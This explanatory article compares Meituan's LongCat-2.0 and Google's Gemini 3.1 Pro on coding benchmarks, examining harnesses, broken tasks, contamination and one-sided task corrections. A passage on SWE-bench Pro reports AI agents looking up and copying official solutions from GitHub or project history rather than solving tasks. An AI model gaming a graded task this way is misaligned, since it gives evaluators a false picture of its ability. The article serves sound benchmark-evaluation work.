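# LongCat-2.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks

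## The July 2026 report and the two models

The Chinese delivery company Meituan announced LongCat-2.0, a large language model aimed mainly at programming, on 30 June 2026. Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro, also a large language model, four months earlier. In Meituan's published results, LongCat-2.0 scores higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on all three programming tests.

On 8 July 2026, TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* reported Meituan's claim that LongCat-2.0 outscored Gemini 3.1 Pro on several benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-bench Pro. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way. The article gave no scores, but it reported that Meituan acknowledged LongCat-2.0 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It also reported that the model had not yet appeared on the major independent evaluations.

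The scores themselves are in the model card, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the page on which the company sets out the model's design, test results and licence. Its results table covers ten tests, and these are the three that Meituan groups under coding:

| Test | LongCat-2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 59.5 | 54.2* | 5.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.8 | 70.7* | 0.1 |
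| SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.3 | 76.9* | 0.4 |

Each score is a percentage of tasks solved. Meituan added the asterisks to mark figures it copied from a published report instead of measuring.

Read strictly, the claim is that LongCat-2.0, in Meituan's own tests, solved a larger percentage of the tasks in three benchmarks than the percentage already published for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is much narrower than claiming that LongCat-2.0 is the better programmer. The two benchmarks TechRadar named have the largest and smallest differences, 5.3 and 0.1 points, but readers of the article had no way to tell them apart. Other outlets were even less precise. The Decoder reported in *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* that LongCat-2.0 beats both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, although Meituan's table has no GPT-5.5 score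 for SWE-bench Multilingual.

### What a coding score measures

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes which token is likely to come next in a sequence, appends one, and repeats the process with the longer sequence. The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine this computation. LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them for each token.

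Such a model can only produce text. To open files or start programs, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and limits during a task. A coding agent is a language model running in a loop inside a harness, where it reads files, runs commands and edits code. Anthropic's Claude Code is a widely used harness, and Meituan advertises LongCat-2.0 as working closely with it and with two others, OpenClaw and Hermes.

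Suppose a program that splits restaurant bills charges three diners 3.33 each for a bill of 10.00, and a user complains that the total comes to 9.99. The complaint, more or less as the user wrote it, becomes the task description. The harness gives the model this description, some standing instructions and a list of available commands. The model first outputs a command to search the project for the word "split". The harness runs the search and appends the result to the text, and the model then requests the file that contains the word. After a few more rounds, the model replaces two lines of code so that leftover cents go to the first diners on the list, and the harness writes the change into the file. The agent may then run the project's existing tests, find that the change has broken something else, and try again. The loop ends when the model outputs a message that the work is finished or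 when the harness reaches its time or step limit.

The repair is then graded with tests, which are short pieces of code that call the program and check its answer. Some of these tests are hidden from the agent. One might check that 10.00 split three ways still adds up to 10.00, another might split 0.05 seven ways, and several more would check that unrelated parts of the program still behave as before. Hiding the tests helps catch an agent that patched only the case in the complaint. If it merely added a cent whenever three people split 10.00, it would pass the three-way test but fail the seven-way one. The task counts as resolved only if every required test passes, so the agent gets no credit for a repair that is nearly correct.

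The resolve rate is the percentage of a benchmark's tasks that a model completes successfully. LongCat-2.0's resolve rate on SWE-bench Pro is 59.5%. Of the three coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro consists of long repairs to large projects, SWE-bench Multilingual covers repairs in a range of programming languages, and Terminal-Bench consists of jobs at a computer's command line. In all three, a program grades the work and no human judges the quality of the code.

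Given this set-up, a score belongs to a model and a harness together, so the maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026) report results for "agent-model pairs". The results table in *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, Google DeepMind's product page for the model, shows how much the harness can matter. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the version before the one Meituan used, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7 per cent with the Terminus-2 harness and 77.3 per cent with OpenAI's own harness, Codex. The 12.6-point gap is more than twice the largest of LongCat-2.0's three leads, though OpenAI reported the higher figure itself and settings other than the harness may also have differed.

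### Meituan and its LongCat models

Meituan is best known for delivering food. According to *China’s Meituan open-sources massive LongCat-2.0 AI model* (Dotson, 2026), it has since expanded into travel booking, ride-hailing and ratings of local businesses, and it entered AI in 2023 by buying the start-up Light Year Beyond for about $281 million. The LongCat team was formed the same year, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Meituan has used earlier LongCat models in its own apps for assistants that recommend restaurants, order meals and book rooms.

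Meituan released the first LongCat model at the start of September 2025. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), by the Meituan LongCat Team, describes a 560-billion-parameter mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. The model used between 18.6 and 31.3 billion parameters per token, with an average of 27 billion. Its weights were open from the beginning, and LMSYS's *LongCat-Flash* (2025) gave developers instructions for running it on their own machines. Meituan followed it with a version for step-by-step reasoning and a separate model for generating video. LongCat-2.0 is also a mixture of experts, with nearly three times as many parameters in total and a little under twice as many active per token. Meituan trained it on chips other than Nvidia's, and most of the headlines were about that rather than the coding scores.

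LongCat-2.0 is no longer Meituan's newest model, as the company released LongCat-2.5 on 2 November 2026. TechNode's *Meituan launches LongCat-2.5 multimodal AI model for extended coding tasks* (2026) reports that the new model adds stronger visual understanding and coding ability. It also has 1.6 trillion total parameters. In the Beijing News article *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破*, 秦 (2026) describes it as building directly on LongCat-2.0.

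### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, at first as a preview for developers. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, lists where people could use the model, from the Gemini app to Google's tools for programmers and large companies. Like LongCat-2.0, it is a mixture of experts and accepts up to a million tokens of input. Google has not released the weights, so anyone testing the model has to use Google's services.

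Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the strongest models available at its release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) described it as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks. It outperformed Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on several benchmarks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model for advanced reasoning tasks* (2026). *Gemini Takes the Lead* records that it went to the top of the Intelligence Index, the firm Artificial Analysis's composite of many tests. The research organisation Epoch AI ranked it third on a separate composite, out of the 161 models Epoch was tracking at the time.

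Gemini 3.1 Pro has since fallen to 38th of 240 in Epoch AI's ranking, with a score of 156 against the best model's 173, because newer models have overtaken it. Some of them were already out when Meituan drew up its table, which also has columns for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. A lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026 was therefore a lead over Google's best model as of February, and does not imply a lead over the strongest coding models of the summer.

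### From the preview to the press reports

Meituan opened a preview of LongCat-2.0 for testing on 24 April 2026, according to industry sources cited in *Meituan's trillion-level parameter large model open testing* (GMT8 Press, 2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model, which is about the same size, on the same day. *美团发布LongCat-2.0大模型* (魏, 2026) reports that Meituan also offered the preview anonymously through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models.

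Meituan formally announced LongCat-2.0 on Tuesday 30 June. That morning, 杨 (2026) reported the SWE-bench Pro scores of 59.5 and 54.2 in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, on the Chinese news site DoNews. Reuters reported more cautiously that Meituan claimed to have matched or exceeded several leading models on some coding and agent tests.

Early reports disagree about what Meituan had released. A model has open weights when anyone may download its parameters and run it, and the press often calls this "open source". Shen (2026) wrote in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, published in the South China Morning Post on 30 June, that Meituan had open-sourced LongCat-2.0 that day, and Dotson wrote the same in a headline. Reuters and DoNews correctly reported that Meituan was going to open the model.

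Meituan open-sourced LongCat-2.0 on 6 July, a date confirmed in Caixin's *美团大模型LongCat-2.0开源 国产芯片宣布完成推理适配* (2026). *美团LongCat-2.0宣布开源，王兴称AI是“必答题”* (陆, 2026), published by the business outlet Yicai, lists the weights, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and the core technical documents as public, but not the training data or training code. The weights carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them under very light conditions.

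For the first six days, outsiders could try LongCat-2.0 only as a hosted service. The weights had been available for two days when TechRadar published its article, which partly explains why it found no independent results to report. TechRadar credits the South China Morning Post as its source, and the July article's comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from Meituan's own announcement, with no second measurement added.

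### Measured and cited scores

Meituan says that scores without an asterisk in its table were "measured in-house under a unified harness", and that scores with one come from each model's official report. It measured all three of LongCat-2.0's coding scores itself. It took all thirteen coding scores for competing models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro's three, from official reports.

Meituan could have measured Gemini 3.1 Pro's coding scores itself. On five of the seven remaining tests in the table, Gemini's score has no asterisk, which means Meituan had access to the model and ran it. The card gives no reason for treating the coding tests differently. Cost may have been one reason, since an agent can use a great many tokens on a single repair.

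It is reasonable to cite a competitor's own score, because a company that runs a competitor's model itself may set it up badly, whether carelessly or deliberately. Google's results table also uses scores that rivals reported for themselves, though it puts them in a separate row and names the harness. The drawback is that the two scores in each row of Meituan's coding table come from different experiments, which may differ in harness, time limit, number of attempts, or the exact version of the tasks. The "unified harness" label doesn't resolve this, because in the coding rows it applies only to LongCat-2.0.

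It is hard to say which of the two models this favours. Developers tend to publish their own models' results under conditions that suit them, so a cited score may well be higher than the one Meituan would have obtained for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meituan could also choose conditions that suited LongCat-2.0. In *LongCat 2.0*, a detailed review on the blog of the software company eesel, Nugraha (2026) concludes from the asterisks that the table is "not one controlled run". Nugraha also looked through Meituan's public code repository for LongCat-2.0 and found a description, a licence and three images, but no evaluation harness, so nobody outside the company can repeat its measurements exactly. An outsider could still run a new comparison of both models under one harness, because LongCat-2.0's weights are open and Gemini 3.1 Pro is sold as a service.

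Meituan also does not identify its source for the 70.7 it cites for Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The score on Google DeepMind's product page is 68.5, on the older version 2.0. Version 2.1 came out on 6 May 2026, eleven weeks after Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the 70.7 must come from a later publication.

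## SWE-bench Pro: 59.5 against 54.2

LongCat-2.0's lead on SWE-bench Pro is the only one of the three larger than half a point. The public version of the test has 731 tasks, so 59.5% is about 435 tasks solved and 54.2% is about 396. The lead is 39 tasks, roughly twice its standard error.

### How the benchmark works

Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built the tasks from the histories of working software projects, which are saved as a series of commits, each a snapshot of the code. The team looked for consecutive commits in which the second fixed a problem or added a feature. It then separated the new tests in the second commit from the rest of the change, called the gold patch, which serves as the reference solution. The agent starts from the older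 commit and has to produce its own solution without seeing the gold patch or the new tests.

SWE-bench Pro excludes changes of ten lines or fewer. The average reference solution has 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, and some tasks might take a professional programmer days.

The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Projects | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source | Anyone can download the tasks |
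| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source | Scale keeps the tasks private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 from start-ups | Scale publishes scores but not tasks |

The held-out set lets Scale check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public tasks. All the open-source projects carry copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected these licences to keep the code out of commercial models' training data, but the licences are only a legal deterrent, and the code is as easy to download as any other.

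For each task, the agent receives the older code and up to three pieces of text. The problem statement describes what is wrong or missing, in the style of a user's report. The requirements list specific behaviour that the hidden tests check. If a task needs new functions, the interface gives their names, inputs and outputs. In one set of runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks with all three texts but only 8.4% with the problem statement alone.

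The agent's change counts as a solution only if the code then passes every test in two hidden groups. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code, and the pass-to-pass tests already pass on it.

### A task from Open Library

Deng and colleagues print one task in full. It comes from Open Library, an Internet Archive website that aims to have a page for every published book. Its BookWorm component looks up missing details, such as the title and authors, on Amazon and in a database called ISBNdb. When the lookups find nothing, the site can end up with a placeholder entry such as "Book 978...", named after the first digits of the book's ISBN. The task is to add Google Books as another source that BookWorm can fall back on.

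The requirements add details that a programmer could not guess. BookWorm may query Google Books only when Amazon has returned nothing for a 13-digit ISBN and the request has two particular options switched on. If Google Books returns more than one result for an ISBN, the program must log a warning and store nothing. The interface then lists the new functions, including `fetch_google_book`, which gets the raw data from Google, and `process_google_book`, which converts the data into Open Library's format.

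An agent would have to find the existing Amazon lookup, write the new functions in the same file, and edit at least three other files so the rest of the site accepts the new records. The problem statement calls for tests with several kinds of Google Books replies, including one with no authors and one with several matches.

If the agent got all of this right but named its function `parse_google_book`, a test that uses `process_google_book` would stop with an error, and the agent would get no credit for working code. The interface gives the name to prevent this. If the Google Books lookup worked but the agent had broken the Amazon one, the fail-to-pass tests would succeed, but a pass-to-pass test of the Amazon lookup would fail, and the task would still count as unsolved.

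### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Pro replaced SWE-bench Verified as the usual coding test in announcements of new models. The original SWE-bench dates from 2023 and draws its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, kept 500 that seemed clear and fair, and published them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

By February 2026, the leading models' scores on SWE-bench Verified were too close to tell the models apart. Google's table for Gemini 3.1 Pro lists that model at 80.6%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8% and GPT-5.2 at 80.0%. On 23 February, four days after Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

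The first is faulty tasks. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. One task, from the code checker Pylint, has hidden tests that import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description. A correct repair that uses any other name fails. If no model could honestly solve any of the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%.

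The second reason is contamination, meaning models had seen the tasks and their solutions in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks, and all three reproduced details of some of them. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the task description and the gold patch, including the exact line numbers. A rising score could therefore reflect memorized solutions rather than better programming. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

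OpenAI recommended the public set of SWE-bench Pro instead. It had also found some contamination in that set when it questioned models, but the cases were fewer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

### Where Google's 54.2 comes from

Meituan accurately copied Gemini 3.1 Pro's 54.2 from Google's model card of February 2026, which lists it as the score on the public set of SWE-bench Pro. Google gave the model one attempt at each task, with its thinking level set to "High". Thinking, or reasoning, is text a model writes to work through a problem before it acts, and a higher level allows more of it.

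The card lists Terminus-2 as the harness for Terminal-Bench but lists no harness for SWE-bench Pro, and it refers readers to a separate page for methods. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, an evaluation note for a related model, specifies one attempt per task with default sampling settings, and notes that Google averages several trials on smaller benchmarks. Google may have done the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

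In the same row, Gemini 3 Pro scored 43.3%, GPT-5.2 scored 55.6% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 56.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore did much better on this test than its predecessor, but two OpenAI models were already ahead of it when it came out.

### What Meituan disclosed about its 59.5

Meituan's model card gives less detail, omitting the harness behind the 59.5, the number of attempts and the thinking level. It doesn't name the task set either, but Meituan must have used the public one, because Scale does not release the other two.

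Secondary accounts add two conditions that the model card does not confirm. The first is that Meituan changed some of the tasks. Nugraha quotes a note from Meituan that it ran SWE-bench with "problematic tasks corrected". He does not say which tasks were corrected or how many, and the wording could also cover SWE-bench Multilingual. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Model Card* (2026), a page by the maker of an AI web browser, attributes the same words to the model card, which does not contain them. The page also repeats the newsletter AlphaSignal's interpretation that Meituan corrected the tasks by hand before scoring.

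The second condition, that LongCat-2.0 ran with reasoning switched off, is unconfirmed. The claim is third-hand, from another Tabbit page that summarizes Nugraha's review. The model card includes instructions for switching thinking on and off, so such a run was possible, but it does not link either setting to the scores. The corrected-tasks note is better supported because Nugraha quotes Meituan directly.

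| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 54.2 | LongCat-2.0: 59.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Google | Meituan |
| Task set | Public | Public, by inference |
| Attempts per task | One | Not in the model card |
| Thinking | High | Off, according to Tabbit |
| Harness | Not in the model card | "Unified", not named |
| Changes to tasks | None mentioned | Some corrected, according to Nugraha |

If both accounts are right, the two conditions probably have opposite effects. Reasoning usually helps a model with long repairs, so LongCat-2.0 might have scored higher with reasoning on. Meituan would also have tested the model in a mode that few customers use. Nugraha reports that reasoning is on by default in Meituan's service and accounted for about 94% of the tokens the model produced on the marketplace OpenRouter.

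Other developers have disclosed more. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, states that its developers ran SWE-bench Pro with the Mini-SWE-Agent harness and altered the official test environment so that agents could not find the solution in the project's history.

### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro

Meituan had good reason to correct tasks. The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* presented an audit, assisted by Anthropic's Claude, of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common problem was overly lenient tests. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, requires a way to register by invitation without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. Another task has an incorrect test. The program must decide whether 3 is "not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4, which is true, but the test expects false.

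VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported in May 2026 that the company Datacurve had measured how often SWE-bench Pro's grading is wrong. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each solution worked. By that standard, SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong solutions and rejected 24% of the correct ones. The sample is small, and Datacurve was promoting its own benchmark, DeepSWE.

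OpenAI then audited all 731 public tasks, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code investigated these, and a researcher who checked their findings judged 200 to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken. The audit found four kinds of fault: tests that require one particular implementation, descriptions that omit something the tests require, tests that check too little, and misleading descriptions.

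OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) dates the withdrawal to 8 July, the same day TechRadar reported LongCat-2.0's lead on the benchmark.

The most thorough audit came in October from Scale AI and Reflection AI, and the team included one of the original benchmark's lead authors. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026) reports that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the tasks that AI-assisted audits had flagged. After an engineer rewrote a task description, a second engineer who had never seen the original tried to solve the task from the new text alone. The team kept the rewrite only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89.

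That makes 480 tasks, or 66%, about twice OpenAI's estimate. But OpenAI was counting tasks it considered broken, while for 223 of the repaired tasks, Dan and colleagues changed only grading files, for example so that a script ran the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. Such a fault matters only if it changes a result. OpenAI's models compete on the benchmark, Datacurve had a rival test, and Scale wants its own test to remain in use. Since auditors with such different interests all found many faults, the version Google used in February almost certainly had many unfair tasks.

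### How correcting tasks on one side moves the gap

Faulty tasks do not by themselves favour either model. If two models face the same bad tests, the faults tend to make them look more alike, because some good solutions fail and some bad ones pass. Datacurve's error rates give an idea of the size of this effect. If a model's solutions are truly correct on a share *p* of the tasks, the tests will report a score of

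0.76*p* + 0.085(1 − *p*) = 0.085 + 0.675*p*.

A true gap of 10 points would then appear as 6.75 points.

One-sided correction is different because it changes only one score. By this formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro's reported 54.2% corresponds to a true rate of about 68%. If Meituan corrected nothing, LongCat-2.0's 59.5% corresponds to about 76%, and its true lead is larger than reported. If Meituan removed every fault, 59.5% is already the true rate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is ahead by about 8 points. The two models are level if Meituan removed about two-fifths of the faults. These figures are rough, since they assume that Datacurve's rates hold for all 731 tasks and for both models. Even so, the ranking could depend on which corrections Meituan made, and the list of those is missing.

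The effect also depends on what Meituan corrected. Adding a missing requirement to a description would tend to raise the score, because a task that nearly every agent failed would become solvable, while tightening a lenient test would tend to lower it. Of the 391 tasks that Dan and colleagues repaired, 357 had faults that can make correct solutions fail, and only 19 had faults that make a task too easy. If Meituan's corrections were similar, they would mostly have raised LongCat-2.0's score. The size of such an effect has been measured on the repaired version of Terminal-Bench.

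Dropping tasks can have the same result. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 396 of 731 tasks. If Google had removed 65 tasks that the model failed, its score would have been 59.5% (396 of 666), the same as LongCat-2.0's.

Correcting the tasks was reasonable, and the corrected test probably measures LongCat-2.0's ability better. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's score predates the corrections, so a fair comparison would require running both models on the corrected test.

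### Solutions within the agent's reach

A second weakness of the benchmark is that an agent can sometimes find the answer instead of working it out. The tasks come from public projects, so the official solution is on GitHub. It may also be in the agent's copy of the project, which can include later commits. An agent that can run commands can look it up. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found models doing this on SWE-bench Verified.

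The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, saw the same behaviour on SWE-bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the fix, which is to hide the project's history until grading and block access to GitHub. CAIS warned that more capable models might still find a way around these measures.

Copying can change a score by far more than the 5.3-point gap between these two models. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the official solution from GitHub, word for word, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 it no longer solved make up nearly 16% of the benchmark. They also cite a competing corrected version of the benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of a model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes.

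Neither the LongCat-2.0 nor the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card mentions whether the agent could access the internet or the project's later history. Either score may therefore include copied solutions, although there is no evidence that either model copied any.

### Scores under a single harness

The two scores would be easier to compare if one outside body ran both models under the same conditions. Dan and colleagues tested eleven systems in October, but not LongCat-2.0 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

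CAIS's results for other models show how much a common harness can change. CAIS ran every model with Terminus-2, which gives the agent a command line and no other tools, and ran the OpenAI models a second time with Codex:

| Model | Developer's own figure | Terminus-2 | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 50.5 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 38.3 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4 | 37.4 | 52.1 |
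| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4 | 56.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6 | 51.4 | – |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' own figures but trails it by 6.2 points under the Terminus-2 harness. The scores for LongCat-2.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also come from each model's own developer, and the 5.3-point gap between them is about the same size as the lead that reversed. Terminus-2 is not a neutral harness, since the OpenAI models did better with Codex, but the reversal shows that a lead of this size can depend on the harness.

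Sources sometimes disagree even about the score a developer reported. CAIS gives Anthropic's reported score for Claude Opus 4.6 as 53.4, while Meituan's table gives 57.3 and also attributes it to the official report.

Spending limits also affect scores. When Deng and colleagues ran GPT-5 in the SWE-agent harness, it solved 41.8% of the public tasks, but only 25.9% in runs with a $2 cost limit. However, Dan and colleagues found that for models with open weights, changing the harness affected cost more than it affected accuracy. If that is true of LongCat-2.0, its 59.5 may depend less on Meituan's unnamed harness than CAIS's results for the GPT models suggest.

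Outside results for Gemini 3.1 Pro come from the older test, SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI measured it at 76%, 4.6 points below Google's figure, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 79%, only about 2 points below the figure in Google's table. If a neutral test of SWE-bench Pro also put Gemini similarly far below Google's 54.2, LongCat-2.0's lead would widen, unless Meituan's own figure also fell.

The model most closely related to Gemini 3.1 Pro in the October results is Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is later and lighter. With the mini-swe-agent harness, it solved 94.9% of the repaired tasks, while Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weights model, solved 97.5%. The gap was much larger on the 51 hardest tasks, where Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 58.8% and Kimi K3 solved 88.2%.

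## Terminal-Bench 2.1: 70.8 against 70.7

LongCat-2.0 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the smallest of its three leads. Published scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro on this test range from 65.6% to 73.8%. LongCat-2.0 would lead by 5.2 points against the lowest of these scores and trail by 3.0 against the highest.

### How the test works

The first version of Terminal-Bench appeared in May 2025 with 80 command-line tasks, some of which soon proved unreliable. One required the agent to download a YouTube video. Merrill and Shaw explain in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (2025) that YouTube kept changing its bot defences, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next. Version 2.0 replaced the first version on 7 November 2025.

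The ICLR paper *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2.0 of the benchmark as 89 tasks modelled on problems from real work, in fields including software engineering, machine learning, security and data science. Every agent in the paper scored below 65%.

Each task has five parts: an instruction for the agent, a container, a human-written reference solution, tests, and limits on time, memory and processors. The container is an isolated system with its own files and programs, so the agent cannot damage anything outside it. The reference solution shows that the task is solvable. The tests run after the agent has stopped. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, they check only the final state of the container, so the agent may use any commands to reach it.

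In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to train a text classifier on Yelp reviews with the free program fastText. The finished classifier must stay under a size limit and reach a minimum accuracy. An agent might begin by listing the files, converting the reviews into the format that fastText reads, and training a first classifier. If this one is accurate enough but too big, the agent might compress it, find that the accuracy has dropped below the minimum, and train another with different settings. Each round uses up some of the time allowed for the whole task.

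The tests then load the saved file, check its size and measure its accuracy. An accurate classifier gets no credit if it is slightly too big or saved in the wrong place. A faster machine lets an agent try more settings before time runs out, so the same model is more likely to pass.

Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The official leaderboard therefore requires five attempts at each of the 89 tasks, or 445 in all, and the score is the percentage that succeed. Suppose an agent solves 55 tasks on all five attempts, 20 on two of the five, and 14 on none. It succeeds on 275 + 40 = 315 attempts, which is 70.8% of 445.

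One more successful attempt would raise that score by 0.22 points, more than twice LongCat-2.0's 0.1-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chance error in a test with 89 tasks is many times larger than the lead.

### The repairs of May 2026

Terminal-Bench 2.1 came out on 6 May 2026 with repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks. Users had filed more than 50 fault reports within months of version 2.0's release. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team handled these reports. One AI agent collected each task's files, the records of past attempts and the users' reports. A second agent classified the fault and drafted a repair, and a third ran the reference solution and challenged the diagnosis. The human maintainers decided what to change. The Chinese AI company Z.ai had already flagged 11 of the 28 tasks in its own corrected version of the test.

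The repaired tasks had three kinds of fault, and some tasks had more than one:

- **Instructions that did not match the tests.** This was the most common fault, in 57% of the repaired tasks, or 16. Some correct solutions failed because the tests checked for something the instructions had not mentioned.
- **Changes in the outside world.** Some tasks depended on software packages or websites that had changed since the release. Terminal-Bench counted nine such tasks in May, and Buchanan and colleagues count 12.
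- **Limits that were too tight.** In eight tasks, a valid solution could not reliably finish with the time, memory or processors allowed. The team raised these limits, aiming for at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed.

The team's standard example of a mismatch is the task `query-optimize`, in which the agent has to make a slow database query faster. The Terminal-Bench team explained in May that the instructions specified one dialect of the database language SQL (PostgreSQL), while the tests required another (Spark SQL). Buchanan and colleagues describe a different fault in the same task. They report that the tests required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions did not mention. Either fault could make an agent fail even if it followed the instructions.

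The repairs raised most scores, but by very different amounts. These are five of the 14 combinations of model and harness that Terminal-Bench compared:

| Model | Harness | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 58.0 | 70.1 | +12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminus-2 | 62.9 | 63.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminus-2 | 63.0 | 70.7 | +7.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 61.3 | 67.1 | +5.8 |
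| GPT-5.4 | Terminus-2 | 55.1 | 54.8 | −0.3 |

Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code gained the most from version 2.0 to version 2.1. On version 2.0, the model scored 4.9 points lower with Claude Code than with Terminus-2, the Terminal-Bench team's own harness, but on version 2.1 it scored 6.3 points higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained at least 5.8 points with no change to the model. That gain is 58 times LongCat-2.0's 0.1-point lead.

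Buchanan and colleagues found that pass rates on five tasks rose from 15% or less to more than 50%, accounting for about 63% of the total change on the repaired tasks. Agents had often been solving these five correctly, but the old tests had rejected their solutions. A few other repairs made the tests stricter and lowered pass rates.

The order of the agents changed much less than their scores. Across 19 agents, the rankings on the two versions have a correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. So the faults in version 2.0 had little effect on comparisons between a strong agent and a weak one, but they could easily change which of two agents with close scores ranked higher.

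Meituan's table labels both scores 2.1, so the repairs should not favour either model here. But correcting only one side of a comparison, as Meituan appears to have done on SWE-bench Pro, could matter a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points from the Terminal-Bench repairs, more than twice LongCat-2.0's lead on SWE-bench Pro.

### Where Gemini's 70.7 comes from

Google's own reports from the time do not contain the 70.7. The company's first figure on version 2.1 is 70.3, which appears in the May model card for a lighter model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026). Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the card's methods note, explains that Google took this number from Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard and used only results with Terminus-2.

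The 70.7 most likely comes from another row of the same Terminal-Bench leaderboard. An earlier version listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 70.7 with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line harness, in a run dated 5 May 2026. The run used five attempts per task and the high thinking level. A member of the Terminal-Bench team ran the evaluation and verified the result.

Meituan may have copied the 70.7 from a secondhand source. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announces a newer family of models, lists the same scores as Meituan for Gemini 3.1 Pro (70.7) and Claude Opus 4.8 (78.9), without naming a harness for either. OpenAI published that page on 9 July, after Meituan's announcement, but R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) had charted both figures in June, from scores that OpenAI had reported.

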